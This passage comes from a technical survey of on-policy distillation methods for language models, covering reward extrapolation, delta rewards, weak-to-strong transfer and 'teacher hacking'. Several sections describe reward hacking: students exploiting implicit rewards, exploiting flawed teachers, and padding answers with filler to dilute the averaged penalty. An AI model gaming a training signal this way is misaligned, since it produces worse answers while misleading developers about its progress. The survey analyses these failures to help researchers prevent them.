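| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

Accuracy and answer length both rose steadily as λ increased from 0 to 1, so a developer could lower λ to get shorter answers at some loss of accuracy. The student outperformed its teacher at 1.25, but at 1.5 training could become unstable and scores fell. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the student "hacking the implicit reward", because some tokens have very large ratios for reasons unrelated to quality.

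For example, if the teacher gives a rare token a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the reference gives it 1 in 10 million, the ratio is 1,000. Before rescaling, the optimum gives the token a probability of 0.0006 at λ = 1.25, 0.003 at λ = 1.5 and 0.1 at λ = 2. If every position had one such token, a 1,000-token answer would contain about three of them at λ = 1.5, compared with one per ten answers from the teacher.

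Answers also kept getting longer as λ rose above 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward is biased towards length. Longer reasoning often helps on competition problems, so some of the gain at λ = 1.25 may come from longer answers.

Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning took the mathematics teacher from 46.0% to 46.9%, short of the student's 48.0%, so extra training did not explain the student's gain. With better-trained teachers, the student's lead shrank in mathematics but grew slightly in code. After 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, the mathematics teacher scored 51.9% and its extrapolated student 52.2%. For code, the scores were 63.1% and 64.3%. The mathematics result suggests that extrapolation partly makes up for training the teacher has not yet had, but the code result does not fit that explanation.

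In *DreOPD*, Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied extrapolation to image generators and proved that it raises the expected reward if the teacher is the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the reference. The teacher is then the reference reweighted by exp(r/β), so raising that factor to the power λ is equivalent to dividing the penalty coefficient β by λ. The expected reward rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward divided by β. Yang and colleagues trained their teachers with no KL penalty, so the condition could hold only approximately. Their sweep also found a decline at λ = 1.5, whereas the theorem predicts improvement at every λ.

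The same method can merge several specialist teachers into one student. When Yang and colleagues distilled the mathematics and code teachers together, λ = 1.25 gave 47.7% on mathematics and 62.0% on code, compared with 46.4% and 60.6% for ordinary distillation. Averaging the teachers' parameters and extrapolating from the original model, which needs no training, scored slightly higher than λ = 1.25 on code (62.6%) but lower on mathematics (45.0%).

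### Subtracting the teacher's own base

When the teacher started as a copy of the student, the student's starting model and the teacher's earlier checkpoint are the same model. With a larger teacher they differ. Write πS for the student's starting model and πB for the teacher's base, meaning the teacher before the post-training that a developer wants to transfer. The reward with the student's start as reference splits into two parts:

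log( πT / πS ) = log( πT / πB ) + log( πB / πS )

The ratio πT / πB records what post-training changed. The ratio πB / πS records how two untrained-for-the-task models of different sizes happen to differ, including their knowledge and habits of phrasing. To see where this matters, rewrite the generalised objective as

(λ − 1) · E[ log( πT / πref ) ] − KL(πθ ‖ πT)

The student learns to match the teacher and earns a bonus for going further. If πS is the reference, the bonus also rewards differences that come only from model size. Yang and colleagues propose using πB as the reference instead, a change they call reward correction.

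The uncorrected reward improved on ordinary distillation. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and the student's initial checkpoint as the reference, λ = 1.25 raised the average mathematics score from 23.1% to 25.4% for a 1.7B student, and from 42.6% to 45.3% for a 4B student. Yang and colleagues did not have that teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, so they tested the correction with their own 4B teachers and a 1.7B student, using only one small teacher–student pair each for mathematics and code. The correction raised the average further in both domains.

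The correction takes more compute because the teacher's base, which is as large as the teacher, must also score every rollout. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of extrapolation with the teacher's base at 19% to 26% of training time for Qwen3 students and 9% for a Gemma 4 student.

### The delta reward

Heo and colleagues go further and make the teacher's change the main reward. Their delta reward for a token is

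log πT − log πB

with everything before the token given. The student's own probability does not appear. Their πB is the model straight after pre-training, so the difference covers all of post-training, instruction tuning included.

The motivation for the delta reward is that ordinary distillation can reward a mistake. Heo and colleagues fed the models a deliberately wrong answer in which cooling water turns into steam. The words "into steam" received a positive teacher advantage because the 4B teacher gave them a low probability, but the 1.7B student gave them an even lower one. With invented numbers, a teacher probability of 0.001 and a student probability of 0.0002 give an advantage of +1.6. If the teacher's base model gives the token a probability of 0.01, the delta reward is −2.3. The actual delta reward for those words was negative, as it was for the key errors in two other questions.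 The three examples were hand-picked, but they show how comparing models of different sizes can mislead.

Used alone, the delta reward has a bad optimum. Its average is a sum of fixed per-token rewards weighted by the student's probabilities, so the student maximises it by putting all its probability on the token with the largest reward. With the earlier teacher (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a base of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the delta rewards are 0, +0.41 and −0.69, so the best student always chooses B. In generalised distillation, the KL penalty prevents this. Using the delta reward alone corresponds to an infinite λ.

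Heo and colleagues' method, OPD², uses a stopping rule instead of a penalty. It first centres the delta reward and the teacher advantage by subtracting each one's average over the student's next-token distribution. If the two centred values for a sampled token have the same sign, the method updates that token with the centred delta reward; otherwise the update is zero.

Without centring, teacher advantages are mostly negative, even for tokens that the student should produce more often. Centring makes the signs comparable, but it does not prevent the collapse by itself, since subtracting the same number from every token's advantage leaves the expected update unchanged.

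The table continues the example with two stages of a student's training.

| Student's probabilities | Centred delta reward | Centred teacher advantage | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | +0.02, +0.42, −0.68 | +0.23, +0.05, −0.65 | All three tokens |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | −0.09, +0.31, −0.79 | +0.21, −0.26, +0.02 | None |

In the first row, the signs agree everywhere, and B gets the strongest push upwards. By the second row, B has passed the teacher's 0.3. The delta reward would push it higher, but the teacher advantage is now negative, so training stops without the student matching the teacher exactly. The rule blocks updates that would take the student further from the teacher, but nothing moves it back, so where it settles depends on its path.

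Heo and colleagues trained students for 100 steps on mathematics, science and code, with larger teachers from the same model family. The extrapolation column uses λ = 1.25, with the teacher's base model as the reference.

| Student and test | Before | Ordinary | Extrapolation | OPD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, no thinking, mathematics | 34.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, no thinking, mathematics | 46.9 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
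| Qwen3 1.7B, thinking, mathematics | 59.2 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking, mathematics | 73.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking, code | 50.8 | 50.7 | 54.0 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, mathematics | 60.6 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 67.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, code | 55.2 | 36.9 | 45.1 | 49.5 |

OPD² had the best average of the three methods for every model and subject. The difference matters most for students that already reason well, because ordinary distillation often made them worse. However, all three methods made Gemma, a strong coding model, worse at code, and OPD² only limited the loss to about six points.

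On the 1.7B student, replacing the delta reward with the ordinary one lowered scores by 2 to 8 points. The safeguards contributed little. Dropping the sign condition changed the averages by at most 1.2 points in either direction, and dropping the centring by at most 1.1. Heo and colleagues consider the one-token optimum out of reach in practice. A run of 100 steps is too short to approach it, so these results do not show that the delta reward is safe without the sign condition in longer training.

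### A weak teacher for a strong student

If the student is already better than the teacher, copying is harmful, because the optimum of ordinary distillation is the teacher itself. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, address this by giving the two jobs of the reference to two different models. Their method, Direct-OPD, measures the teacher's change against the teacher's base but holds the student to its own starting point:

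E[ log( πT / πB ) ] − α · KL(πθ ‖ πS)

The optimum is

π⋆ = πS · ( πT / πB )^(1/α) / Z

With α = 1 and the teacher and base from the last example, a strong student that starts at (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) should end at (0.90, 0.075, 0.025). Its probability for A stays at 0.90 because post-training did not change the teacher's probability for A. Ordinary distillation would lower the student's probability for A to 0.60.

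Feng and colleagues used two public 1.5B models as the teacher pair. R1-Distill 1.5B is a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and JustRL 1.5B is the same model after reinforcement learning. They transferred the change that reinforcement learning made to three students and tested them on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, before → after reinforcement learning | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
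| Qwen3 1.7B, before → after Direct-OPD | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, before → after Direct-OPD | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| R1-Distill 7B, before → after Direct-OPD | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |

Ordinary distillation from the same teacher lowered the 7B student's AIME 2024 score from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the teacher's. Direct-OPD improved all three students, including the two that started with higher scores than the teacher.

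The reward's strength, α, is hard to set in advance. The size of log(πT / πB) depends on how far the teacher's own training let it move, which a developer cannot recover from the two checkpoints. The best fixed α differed between teacher–student pairs, so Feng and colleagues adjust it during training. They raise α by 1% when the average delta reward on the student's likely tokens is positive and lower it by 1% when the average is negative, within limits of 0.5 and 2.5. A higher delta reward did not reliably go with higher accuracy, so driving it as high as possible would be a mistake. If the pull to πS is too weak, the student can drift into text that both small models find improbable, where their ratio is mostly noise. The ratio may also be mostly noise late in long answers. After 40 steps, Qwen3 1.7B scored 48.8% when training answers stopped at 2,000 tokens and 45.6% when they ran to 6,000.

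Several later methods share this structure. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) multiplies the student's base by a power of the ratio between a better and a worse model, and uses the result as a stand-in teacher. This target is the Direct-OPD optimum, with the exponent written directly. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) rederives this target and notes that models with a shared vocabulary can combine their raw scores without converting them to probabilities. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), which adds a gate to the transfer, states that the ratio recovers the teacher's reward only at an idealised optimum.

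### Transfer or direct reinforcement learning

A weak teacher is attractive because training it takes less compute. In Feng and colleagues' setup, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 A100 processors for the 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model. Transferring the small model's change to the 7B model added about 4 hours on 8 processors. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the transfer also gave the 7B model a higher score than training it directly.

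Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics, and found that direct reinforcement learning on the student beat every transfer from a weaker teacher. With a 0.5B teacher, the 14B student's best score was 77.7% using ordinary distillation and 79.9% using a delta reward. With a 14B teacher, its best score was 87.3%. When the teacher and student were the same size, the best distillation score was always within half a point of direct reinforcement learning.

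The two findings are compatible. Feng and colleagues compared methods after equal numbers of steps, with a teacher about a fifth of the student's size. Bao and colleagues compared their results with those at the end of a full reinforcement learning run, and their largest student was 28 times the size of their smallest teacher. A weak teacher seems to provide part of the improvement with less compute, especially when one teacher can serve many students.

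Bao and colleagues also give the broadest comparison of ordinary and delta distillation. Their delta version adds a KL penalty, with a weight of 1, that keeps the student close to its starting model. It gained more accuracy for a given distance from the starting model in 15 of 17 teacher–student pairs, and reached a higher peak gain in 12. Nine of those 12 were among the ten pairs with a weaker teacher. With the 0.5B teacher, its peak was two to four points higher than ordinary distillation's, while with larger teachers the two methods stayed within about a point of each other. Each pair had one run per method, so the smaller differences may be noise.

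One result seems to contradict Feng and colleagues. Under ordinary distillation, every student with a weaker teacher scored above that teacher at its best checkpoint, and the 14B student improved even though it started about 30 points above its 0.5B teacher. After their peaks, the students of the smallest teacher declined most clearly, as one would expect if longer training brings them closer to the teacher. Stopping early may therefore make ordinary distillation useful even with a weak teacher. The training reward kept rising during these declines.

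Transferring the improvement through a chain of increasingly large models did not work better than transferring it directly. Bao and colleagues distilled the 0.5B teacher into a 1.5B model, used that model as the next teacher, and continued up to 14B. The last student peaked at 76.8%, compared with 77.7% for direct transfer.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) objects to using the teacher's change as a target because such a target "carries only the improvements the weak teacher realized", and a strong student might be capable of others. It instead trains the student by reinforcement learning on a real reward and uses the teacher's change only to rescale the updates. The student is then not limited to the teacher's improvements, but it must go through its own reinforcement learning, which Direct-OPD avoids.

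### Which differences carry useful information

In principle, the log-ratio of any two models can serve as a reward. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested many pairs in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a student to maximise the log-ratio, with an equally weighted KL penalty for moving away from the initial student. In most experiments the student was Qwen3 8B, which averaged 18.4% on eight mathematics competitions before training.

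The student's gain depended mostly on how the two models differed. It gained between 10 and 32 points when one model had been produced from the other by reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, but little when the models differed only in size or generation. Subtracting Qwen3 4B from Qwen3 14B changed the score by 0.02 points, and subtracting Qwen3 1.7B from Qwen3 4B raised it by 3.4. This supports the argument for reward correction, since log(πB / πS) is a difference of this second kind.

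Wu and colleagues then kept the same teacher, a Qwen3 4B model that scored 44.7% after reinforcement learning, and varied only the reference model they subtracted from it.

| Model subtracted from the teacher | Qwen3 8B after transfer (%) |
|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint of the same reinforcement learning run | 28.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, the student's own start (ordinary distillation) | 42.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 44.3 |
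| Qwen3 4B, the teacher's base | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47.5 |

The early checkpoint already had most of the teacher's ability, so subtracting it left the student little to learn. Using the teacher's base model as the reference scored three points higher than using the student's initial model. The best reference was a much weaker model from an earlier generation.

That result fits an idea from Lin and colleagues, who damage the reference by reducing its numerical precision or adding noise to its output. A worse reference lies further from the teacher, and the larger difference gives a stronger signal. In their idealised model, each reference is the starting model with its reward tilt changed by ρ, where ρ = 1 for the teacher and ρ = 0 for the starting model. The extrapolated student's tilt is 1 + (λ − 1)(1 − ρ). A degraded reference with ρ = −1 and λ = 1.25 gives 1.5, and so does the undamaged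 model with λ = 1.5. In this model, degrading the reference only has the effect of a larger λ. It would also carry the same risks, and real damage is unlikely to run exactly opposite to the reward. A developer considering a weaker reference should first check whether a larger λ with the usual one works as well.

Model family also limited the gains. Subtracting one Qwen3 model from another did almost nothing for three Qwen2.5 7B students, changing their mathematics results by −1.7, −0.1 and +1.4 points. On code, the same pair raised Qwen3 8B by 2.3 points and lowered Qwen2.5 7B by 6.4. Keeping the Qwen3 teacher but subtracting Qwen2.5 3B instead turned the three mathematics results into gains of 6.7, 2.3 and 5.8 points. Wu and colleagues describe matching the reference to the student's family as one effective choice, but it is not a general rule, since the best reference for Qwen3 8B was a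 Qwen2.5 model.

A simpler interpretation, based on the formula, is that the method is nearly ordinary distillation when the subtracted model resembles the initial student, because πS · πT / πB is then close to πT. By Wu and colleagues' measure, Qwen2.5 3B was much closer to these students than the Qwen3 models were. The gains were also small in absolute terms, since none of the three students reached 10%, compared with the teacher's 44.7%.

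### Several teachers at once

With several teachers, a poor choice of reference can let one outweigh the others. In *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) combined teachers by adding their scores for every token. They measured each teacher's scores against either the student's starting model or the model that teacher was trained from. The student started as R1-Distill 1.5B. Two of the teachers, Nemotron 1.5B and JustRL 1.5B, were trained from the same model, so the choice made no difference to their scores. A third, Polaris 7B, was trained from the 7B version.

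For Polaris, the pull towards its 7B base produced gradients about twice as large as those from its post-training changes. When Xu and colleagues measured both teachers against the student's starting model, one teacher's contribution was 5.2 times the size of the other's. Measuring Polaris against its own base instead reduced the ratio to 1.44 and brought the combined target about five times closer to the student.

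The better balance did not always improve accuracy. With two teachers, the methods scored about the same, 44.9% for delta distillation and 45.1% for the ordinary version. With three, delta distillation scored higher on mathematics (33.5% against 29.4%) but 1.3 points lower on science and instruction following, which the training prompts did not cover. The mathematics gain came mainly from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so each one changes the three-test average by 1.1 points. Both three-teacher students scored lower on mathematics than the weakest of their teachers, which reached 46.6% under the same test procedure, although the students had trained for only 100 steps.

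When each prompt had a single teacher and every batch mixed the subjects, the methods differed by only 0.6 points over five benchmarks. When the subjects were taught one after the other, delta distillation led by 5.7 points in one order and 1.6 in the other, but no difference on an individual benchmark remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Delta distillation learned faster from Polaris alone. It scored 47.9% on mathematics after 28 processor-hours, while the ordinary version's best checkpoint reached 46.5% after 43.

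### Matching the reference to the setting

If the teacher started as a copy of the student, the student's initial model is both the natural reference and the teacher's base. Ordinary distillation is a sound default and needs no third model. A developer who wants the student to outperform the teacher can try λ = 1.25 while monitoring answer length, but should expect a gain of at most about two points.

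When the teacher is a larger model from the same family as the student, the teacher's base model is a better reference than the student's initial checkpoint. If the teacher's base model is unavailable, the student's initial checkpoint still works for mild extrapolation. Extrapolation with λ = 1.25 requires a smaller change to an existing setup than OPD², but OPD² did better in the only direct comparison and used about the same amount of compute.

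Training a student that is stronger than its teacher requires two references, the teacher's base model in the reward and the student's own starting model in the penalty. The penalty's weight has to be tuned for each teacher-student pair, using accuracy on held-out problems rather than the delta reward. If the budget allows, reinforcement learning directly on the student is likely to give a better final model.

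The evidence for delta rewards is weak when the teacher and student come from different model families, so a short trial should come before any long run. With several teachers, a teacher's base needs to be subtracted only if that teacher did not start from the student's own model. The base should be the exact checkpoint from which the training stage being transferred began. Models with different tokenizers also need an explicit rule for matching their tokens.

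## When a student trained on a fixed dataset exploits its teacher

A student can keep getting closer to its teacher while its answers get worse. Bao and colleagues' students showed signs of this, as their accuracy peaked and then fell while the training reward kept rising. Tiapkin and colleagues designed an experiment to measure the effect directly. The effect mainly concerns students that train repeatedly on a fixed set of teacher answers.

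### Definition

Let ρ be the true distribution of good answers, πT the teacher, and πₖ the student after k training steps. Tiapkin and colleagues define teacher hacking, relative to a chosen measure of distance such as KL divergence, as the case where, as k grows,

dist(πₖ, πT) decreases while dist(πₖ, ρ) increases

They measure both distances on prompts the student never trained on, which separates teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted student improves on its training examples but not on new prompts, so a developer can detect overfitting by comparing student and teacher on held-out data. This comparison doesn't reveal teacher hacking, because the student still gets closer to the teacher on held-out data.

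The invented example below has three possible answers and uses forward KL.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Distance to teacher | Distance to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Student, early | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Student, later | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Student, last | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

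The student first learns from the teacher that A is the best answer, which is correct, and its distances to the teacher and to the truth both fall. It then copies the teacher's mistaken preference for C over B, and its distance to the truth nearly triples.

### An experiment with a known truth

Nobody knows ρ for real tasks, so Tiapkin and colleagues replaced it with an oracle, a model whose answers count as correct by definition. Their oracle is Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained to follow instructions. The teachers and students are smaller T5 models with 77 million (small), 250 million (base) or 800 million (large) parameters.

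Training has two stages. The oracle first answers a set of prompts, and both the teacher and the student go through SFT on its answers. The student then learns from the teacher on a larger set of prompts by matching the teacher's whole next-token distribution at every position. In this stage the oracle is used only for evaluation.

| Task | Prompts answered by the oracle | Prompts for distillation |
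|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles (XSum) | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Translating English to German (WMT-14) | 50,000 | 450,000 |
| Following varied instructions (Natural Instructions) | 100,000 | 500,000 |

The paper is inconsistent about the first figure, which is 100,000 in its list of settings. Distillation ran for 50 epochs (passes through the prompts) to give slow effects time to appear.

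The proxy measure is the student's distance from the teacher, KL(πT ‖ πθ), and the golden measure is the student's distance from the oracle μ, KL(μ ‖ πθ). Both are totals over a whole answer. Since the oracle never changes, a rise of 1 in the golden measure means a typical oracle answer has become about 2.7 times less likely under the student.

In the main experiment, the large model taught the base model to summarise news articles, using one stored teacher answer per prompt. The golden measure plotted against the proxy formed a U-shaped curve. As the proxy fell from about 13 to 9, the golden measure first fell to roughly 18.8 and then rose, but stayed below 20. It had started the run at about 21, so the rise undid at most about half of the improvement.

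### Stored answers and fresh answers

Tiapkin and colleagues then repeated the run with new answers for every batch, written either by the teacher or by the current student. The golden measure no longer turned upwards. With either source, the proxy fell to about 7 and the golden measure to about 17, both better than with stored answers. The training loss was lower with stored answers because the student saw the same text repeatedly.

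The same contrast appeared in translation and instruction following. It also appeared when reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL) replaced forward KL as the loss and in both measures. Stored answers did no harm at first, as the golden measure remained stable in runs of one to three epochs.

These results only partly fit the invented example. In that example, the damage comes from copying the teacher's mistake, so fresh answers would not prevent it. In the experiment, students with fresh answers got closer than the others did to both the same flawed teacher and the oracle. Repeated training on the same answers must therefore be part of the cause of the rise. Perhaps the student memorises particular wordings and takes probability away from other good ones, including the oracle's.

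Describing this as exploiting the teacher's imperfections goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Some imperfection is necessary, because a perfect teacher would make the two measures identical. But Tiapkin and colleagues did not vary the teacher's errors while keeping everything else the same. The closest they came was training the small model on stored answers with two different teachers. With the base model as teacher, the proxy levelled off while the golden measure got worse, which they count as teacher hacking even though their definition requires the proxy to fall. With the large model as teacher, the proxy rose slightly, which they classify as overfitting. The student moved away from the oracle in both cases, so the two classifications rest on a small difference in the proxy.

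Fresh answers do not fully prevent teacher hacking either. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind that arises when the teacher scores the student's own new answers.

### More prompts or more answers

Tiapkin and colleagues find that diverse data is the key factor in preventing teacher hacking. In one test, they kept the number of stored answers constant but spread them over fewer prompts. In the other, they kept all the prompts and stored several answers to each. The table shows the results for summarisation, where 50 epochs amount to 10 million training examples.

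| Data | Prompts | Different answers | Uses of each answer | Golden measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stored answer per prompt | 200,000 | 200,000 | 50 | Falls, then rises |
| Half the prompts, two answers each | 100,000 | 200,000 | 50 | Worse |
| A fifth of the prompts, five answers each | 40,000 | 200,000 | 50 | Worse still |
| All prompts, two answers each | 200,000 | 400,000 | 25 | Better |
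| All prompts, three answers each | 200,000 | 600,000 | 17 | Better still |
| A fresh answer every time | 200,000 | 10 million | 1 | Keeps falling |

Extra answers per prompt helped on all three tasks. Using fewer prompts hurt summarisation and instruction following but made almost no difference in translation, perhaps because the translation sentences are already short and similar. Repeating the same answers therefore seems to be the more general cause of teacher exploitation, and a narrow set of prompts makes it worse on some tasks.

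A developer who can collect only a fixed number of teacher answers should spread them over as many different prompts as possible. If prompts are limited, the developer should store several answers to each. Mixing in a small share of new answers from the student also helps. When one batch in ten used new answers and the rest used stored ones, the golden measure levelled off instead of rising. When half the batches used new answers, teacher hacking disappeared. Mixing takes less computation than generating every answer anew, but the teacher must still be available to score the new text.

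### A warning sign without an oracle

Outside an experiment there is no oracle, and a falling proxy looks like success. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest looking at how the proxy falls. With fresh answers it followed a power law,

proxy ≈ c · t⁻ᵃ, so log(proxy) ≈ log c − a · log t

where t is the training time and c and a are constants. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line. With stored answers, the curve bent away from the line around the time teacher hacking set in.

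To apply this test, a developer sets aside some prompts, has the teacher answer them once, and stores the answers with the teacher's next-token probabilities. To compute the proxy for a checkpoint, the developer then only needs to run the student once over the stored text. The developer should space the checkpoints evenly on a logarithmic scale, for example at 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30 epochs, and fit a line to the early ones.

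Suppose the proxy is 14.0 after one epoch and 11.5 after three. On log-log axes, the line through these points has a slope of −0.18 and predicts 9.3 after ten epochs and 7.6 after thirty. If the proxy is 9.0 after thirty epochs, it is well above the line even though it has kept falling. The developer could then go back to an earlier checkpoint or replace part of the stored data with new answers.

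The test has had little validation. Tiapkin and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate or say how large a departure should cause concern. The curve can also bend for harmless reasons. If a small student cannot copy its teacher exactly, its curve will level off above zero whatever data it trains on, and lowering the learning rate during training also slows progress. If the developer has the resources, a short run with fresh answers would give a more reliable comparison than a fitted line.

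The test is also a poor measure of how serious the problem is. When Tiapkin and colleagues spread the stored answers over fewer prompts, the proxy curves were almost identical, but the golden measure got worse. Two runs can therefore look the same on the plot but differ in how far they have moved from the truth.

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove a stronger version of this point for a simplified mathematical model. Their truth, teacher and student are small neural networks with a single hidden layer that output numbers, and the truth depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. Strengthening this factor increases the student's error relative to the truth. It has no effect on how the student learns or on its distance from the teacher, because the factor never enters the training signal. If t₀, t and s are the outputs of the truth,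 the teacher and the student, then

½E[(t₀ − s)²] − ½E[(t − s)²] = ½E[(t₀ − t)²] + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)]

The left side is the student's true error minus its distance from the teacher. When the student copies the teacher perfectly, t − s is zero, and only the teacher's own error remains on the right.

In this model the student sees new inputs at every step, so the error does not come from reusing data. It is also not teacher hacking in the strict sense, which requires the true error to rise during training. Still, the result shows that no test of the proxy can reveal what the teacher itself gets wrong. A bend in the curve may indicate that a student has trained too long on the same answers, but finding the teacher's mistakes requires outside evidence about the truth, such as a set of answers the developer trusts.

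### Larger models and real tasks

The largest student in the oracle experiment had 250 million parameters, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with larger models. It used T5 models, which have separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the answer, whereas most current language models use a single network for both. The oracle also comes from the same family as the teacher and the student, and both had learned from its answers, so the teacher's errors relative to the oracle may differ from a real teacher's errors relative to human judgement.

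Another limitation is that the golden measure records distance from a distribution, not the quality of answers. A student whose summaries were as good as Flan-T5-XL's but written in a different style would score badly. Tiapkin and colleagues do not report whether the summaries or translations became worse to read.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) measures accuracy with larger models, though without an oracle. The researchers distilled Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 1B on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They trained for 150 steps on answers from either the teacher or the student, and varied the learning rate and the direction of KL. The best average accuracy was 73% with the teacher's answers and 72% with the student's. This agrees with the finding that stored answers do no harm in short runs, but the experiment did not test long ones.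 The direction of KL mattered more. Forward KL gave between 71% and 73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and depended more on the source of the answers. Training on the student's own answers helped on harder versions of the arithmetic task.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion for long runs in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained base models on long worked solutions written by other models, keeping the number of updates at 51,200 and varying how often each solution appeared. The scores below are averages over two years of the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

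| Epochs × solutions | Olmo 3 7B (%) | Qwen3 8B (%) | Qwen3 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo 3 was more than twice as accurate after 128 passes through 400 solutions as after a single pass through 51,200. Over the same range, its loss on held-out solutions rose substantially. That loss equals forward KL from the source of the solutions, up to a constant, so it corresponds to the proxy in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiment. By that measure, the student moved away from its teachers while its answers became more accurate, so the log-log test would have flagged a problem during a successful run.

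Part of the explanation is that repetition taught the model to finish its answers. Olmo 3 finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch, and about 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer scores nothing, so learning to finish can outweigh a poorer match to the teacher's wording. This benefit would be much smaller for summaries and translations because they are short.

Repetition still stopped helping the two Qwen3 models eventually. The 4B model did best at 8 epochs and the 8B model at 16, and both then declined. The rule of one to three epochs from the T5 experiments is therefore too strict for long reasoning, but the right number has to be chosen by accuracy on held-out problems. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping once the model predicts almost every token of its training solutions correctly, because gains levelled off or reversed around that point.

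The quality of the teacher seems to affect whether more data helps. When Olmo 3 7B learned from solutions by Qwen3 8B, raising the training budget from 6,400 to 25,600 updates increased the best share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts from 55.0% to 66.6%. With Qwen3 0.6B as the teacher, the same increase lowered that share from 54.0% to 49.5%. Average accuracy with the weak teacher fell by less than a point, so this is only a hint that longer training on a poor teacher's answers does harm. Olmo 3 learned about as well from Qwen3 8B solutions that ended in a wrong answer as from correct ones, so wrong final answers were not clearly harmful in themselves.

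A newer kind of fixed dataset contains the student's own answers. In offline on-policy distillation, the developer samples answers from the student once, has the teacher score them, and reuses both throughout training. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that reusing the scores also makes the teacher's errors permanent. It proposes training first on problems the teacher can solve and measuring how token probabilities change in answers to the problems the teacher can't solve. Those changes determine how much weight each of those answers gets in the distillation loss. On mathematics and code, this method raised scores by up to 2.7 points over plain reuse. It took about 22 GPU-hours, compared with 36 to 48 for methods that sample fresh answers throughout.

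## When a student exploits a teacher that scores its own answers

A student that keeps writing fresh answers can also exploit its teacher, although Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable". They argue that a low reverse KL "always corresponds to a high probability of desirable behavior" from the teacher's point of view.

For the distribution over whole answers, the argument is sound as long as the teacher itself behaves well. Suppose a student gets stuck in a loop in 48% of its answers and the teacher in 1%. Whatever else the two models do, the reverse KL between them is at least

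0.48 · log(0.48 / 0.01) + 0.52 · log(0.52 / 0.99) ≈ 1.5

because sorting answers into two groups, looping and normal, can only lower a KL divergence. A student cannot loop this often and still bring the divergence close to zero.

Real training runs depart from this ideal. Developers often track the signal as an average per token, and a divergence of 1.5 spread over 7,000 tokens is only about 0.0002 per token. The teacher also scores each token given everything the student has already written, including text the teacher would never have produced. Most implementations, including Thinking Machines', give a token no credit for the scores of later tokens. Thinking Machines describe including those scores as "more mathematically correct" but found that it brought no improvement.

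In 2026, several groups reported runs in which the training signal improved while the answers became useless. The student models had at most 7 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks were mathematical.

### How an average rewards padding

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, trace two opposite failures to the average advantage over an answer. Suppose the student's reasoning takes T₀ tokens and has a total advantage of A, and the student then adds filler up to a length of T. The average over the whole answer is

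A / T + ((T − T₀) / T) · (average advantage of the filler)

If the reasoning has gone wrong, A is strongly negative, and a larger T reduces A's share of the average. The table gives an invented example.

| | Tokens | Sum of advantages | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 500 | −300 | −0.60 |
| Filler | 7,500 | −150 | −0.02 |
| Padded answer | 8,000 | −450 | −0.06 |

Padding cuts the average penalty by about 90%, even though it makes the answer no more correct and increases the total penalty by half. As the student adds more filler, the average score approaches the filler's own score of −0.02.

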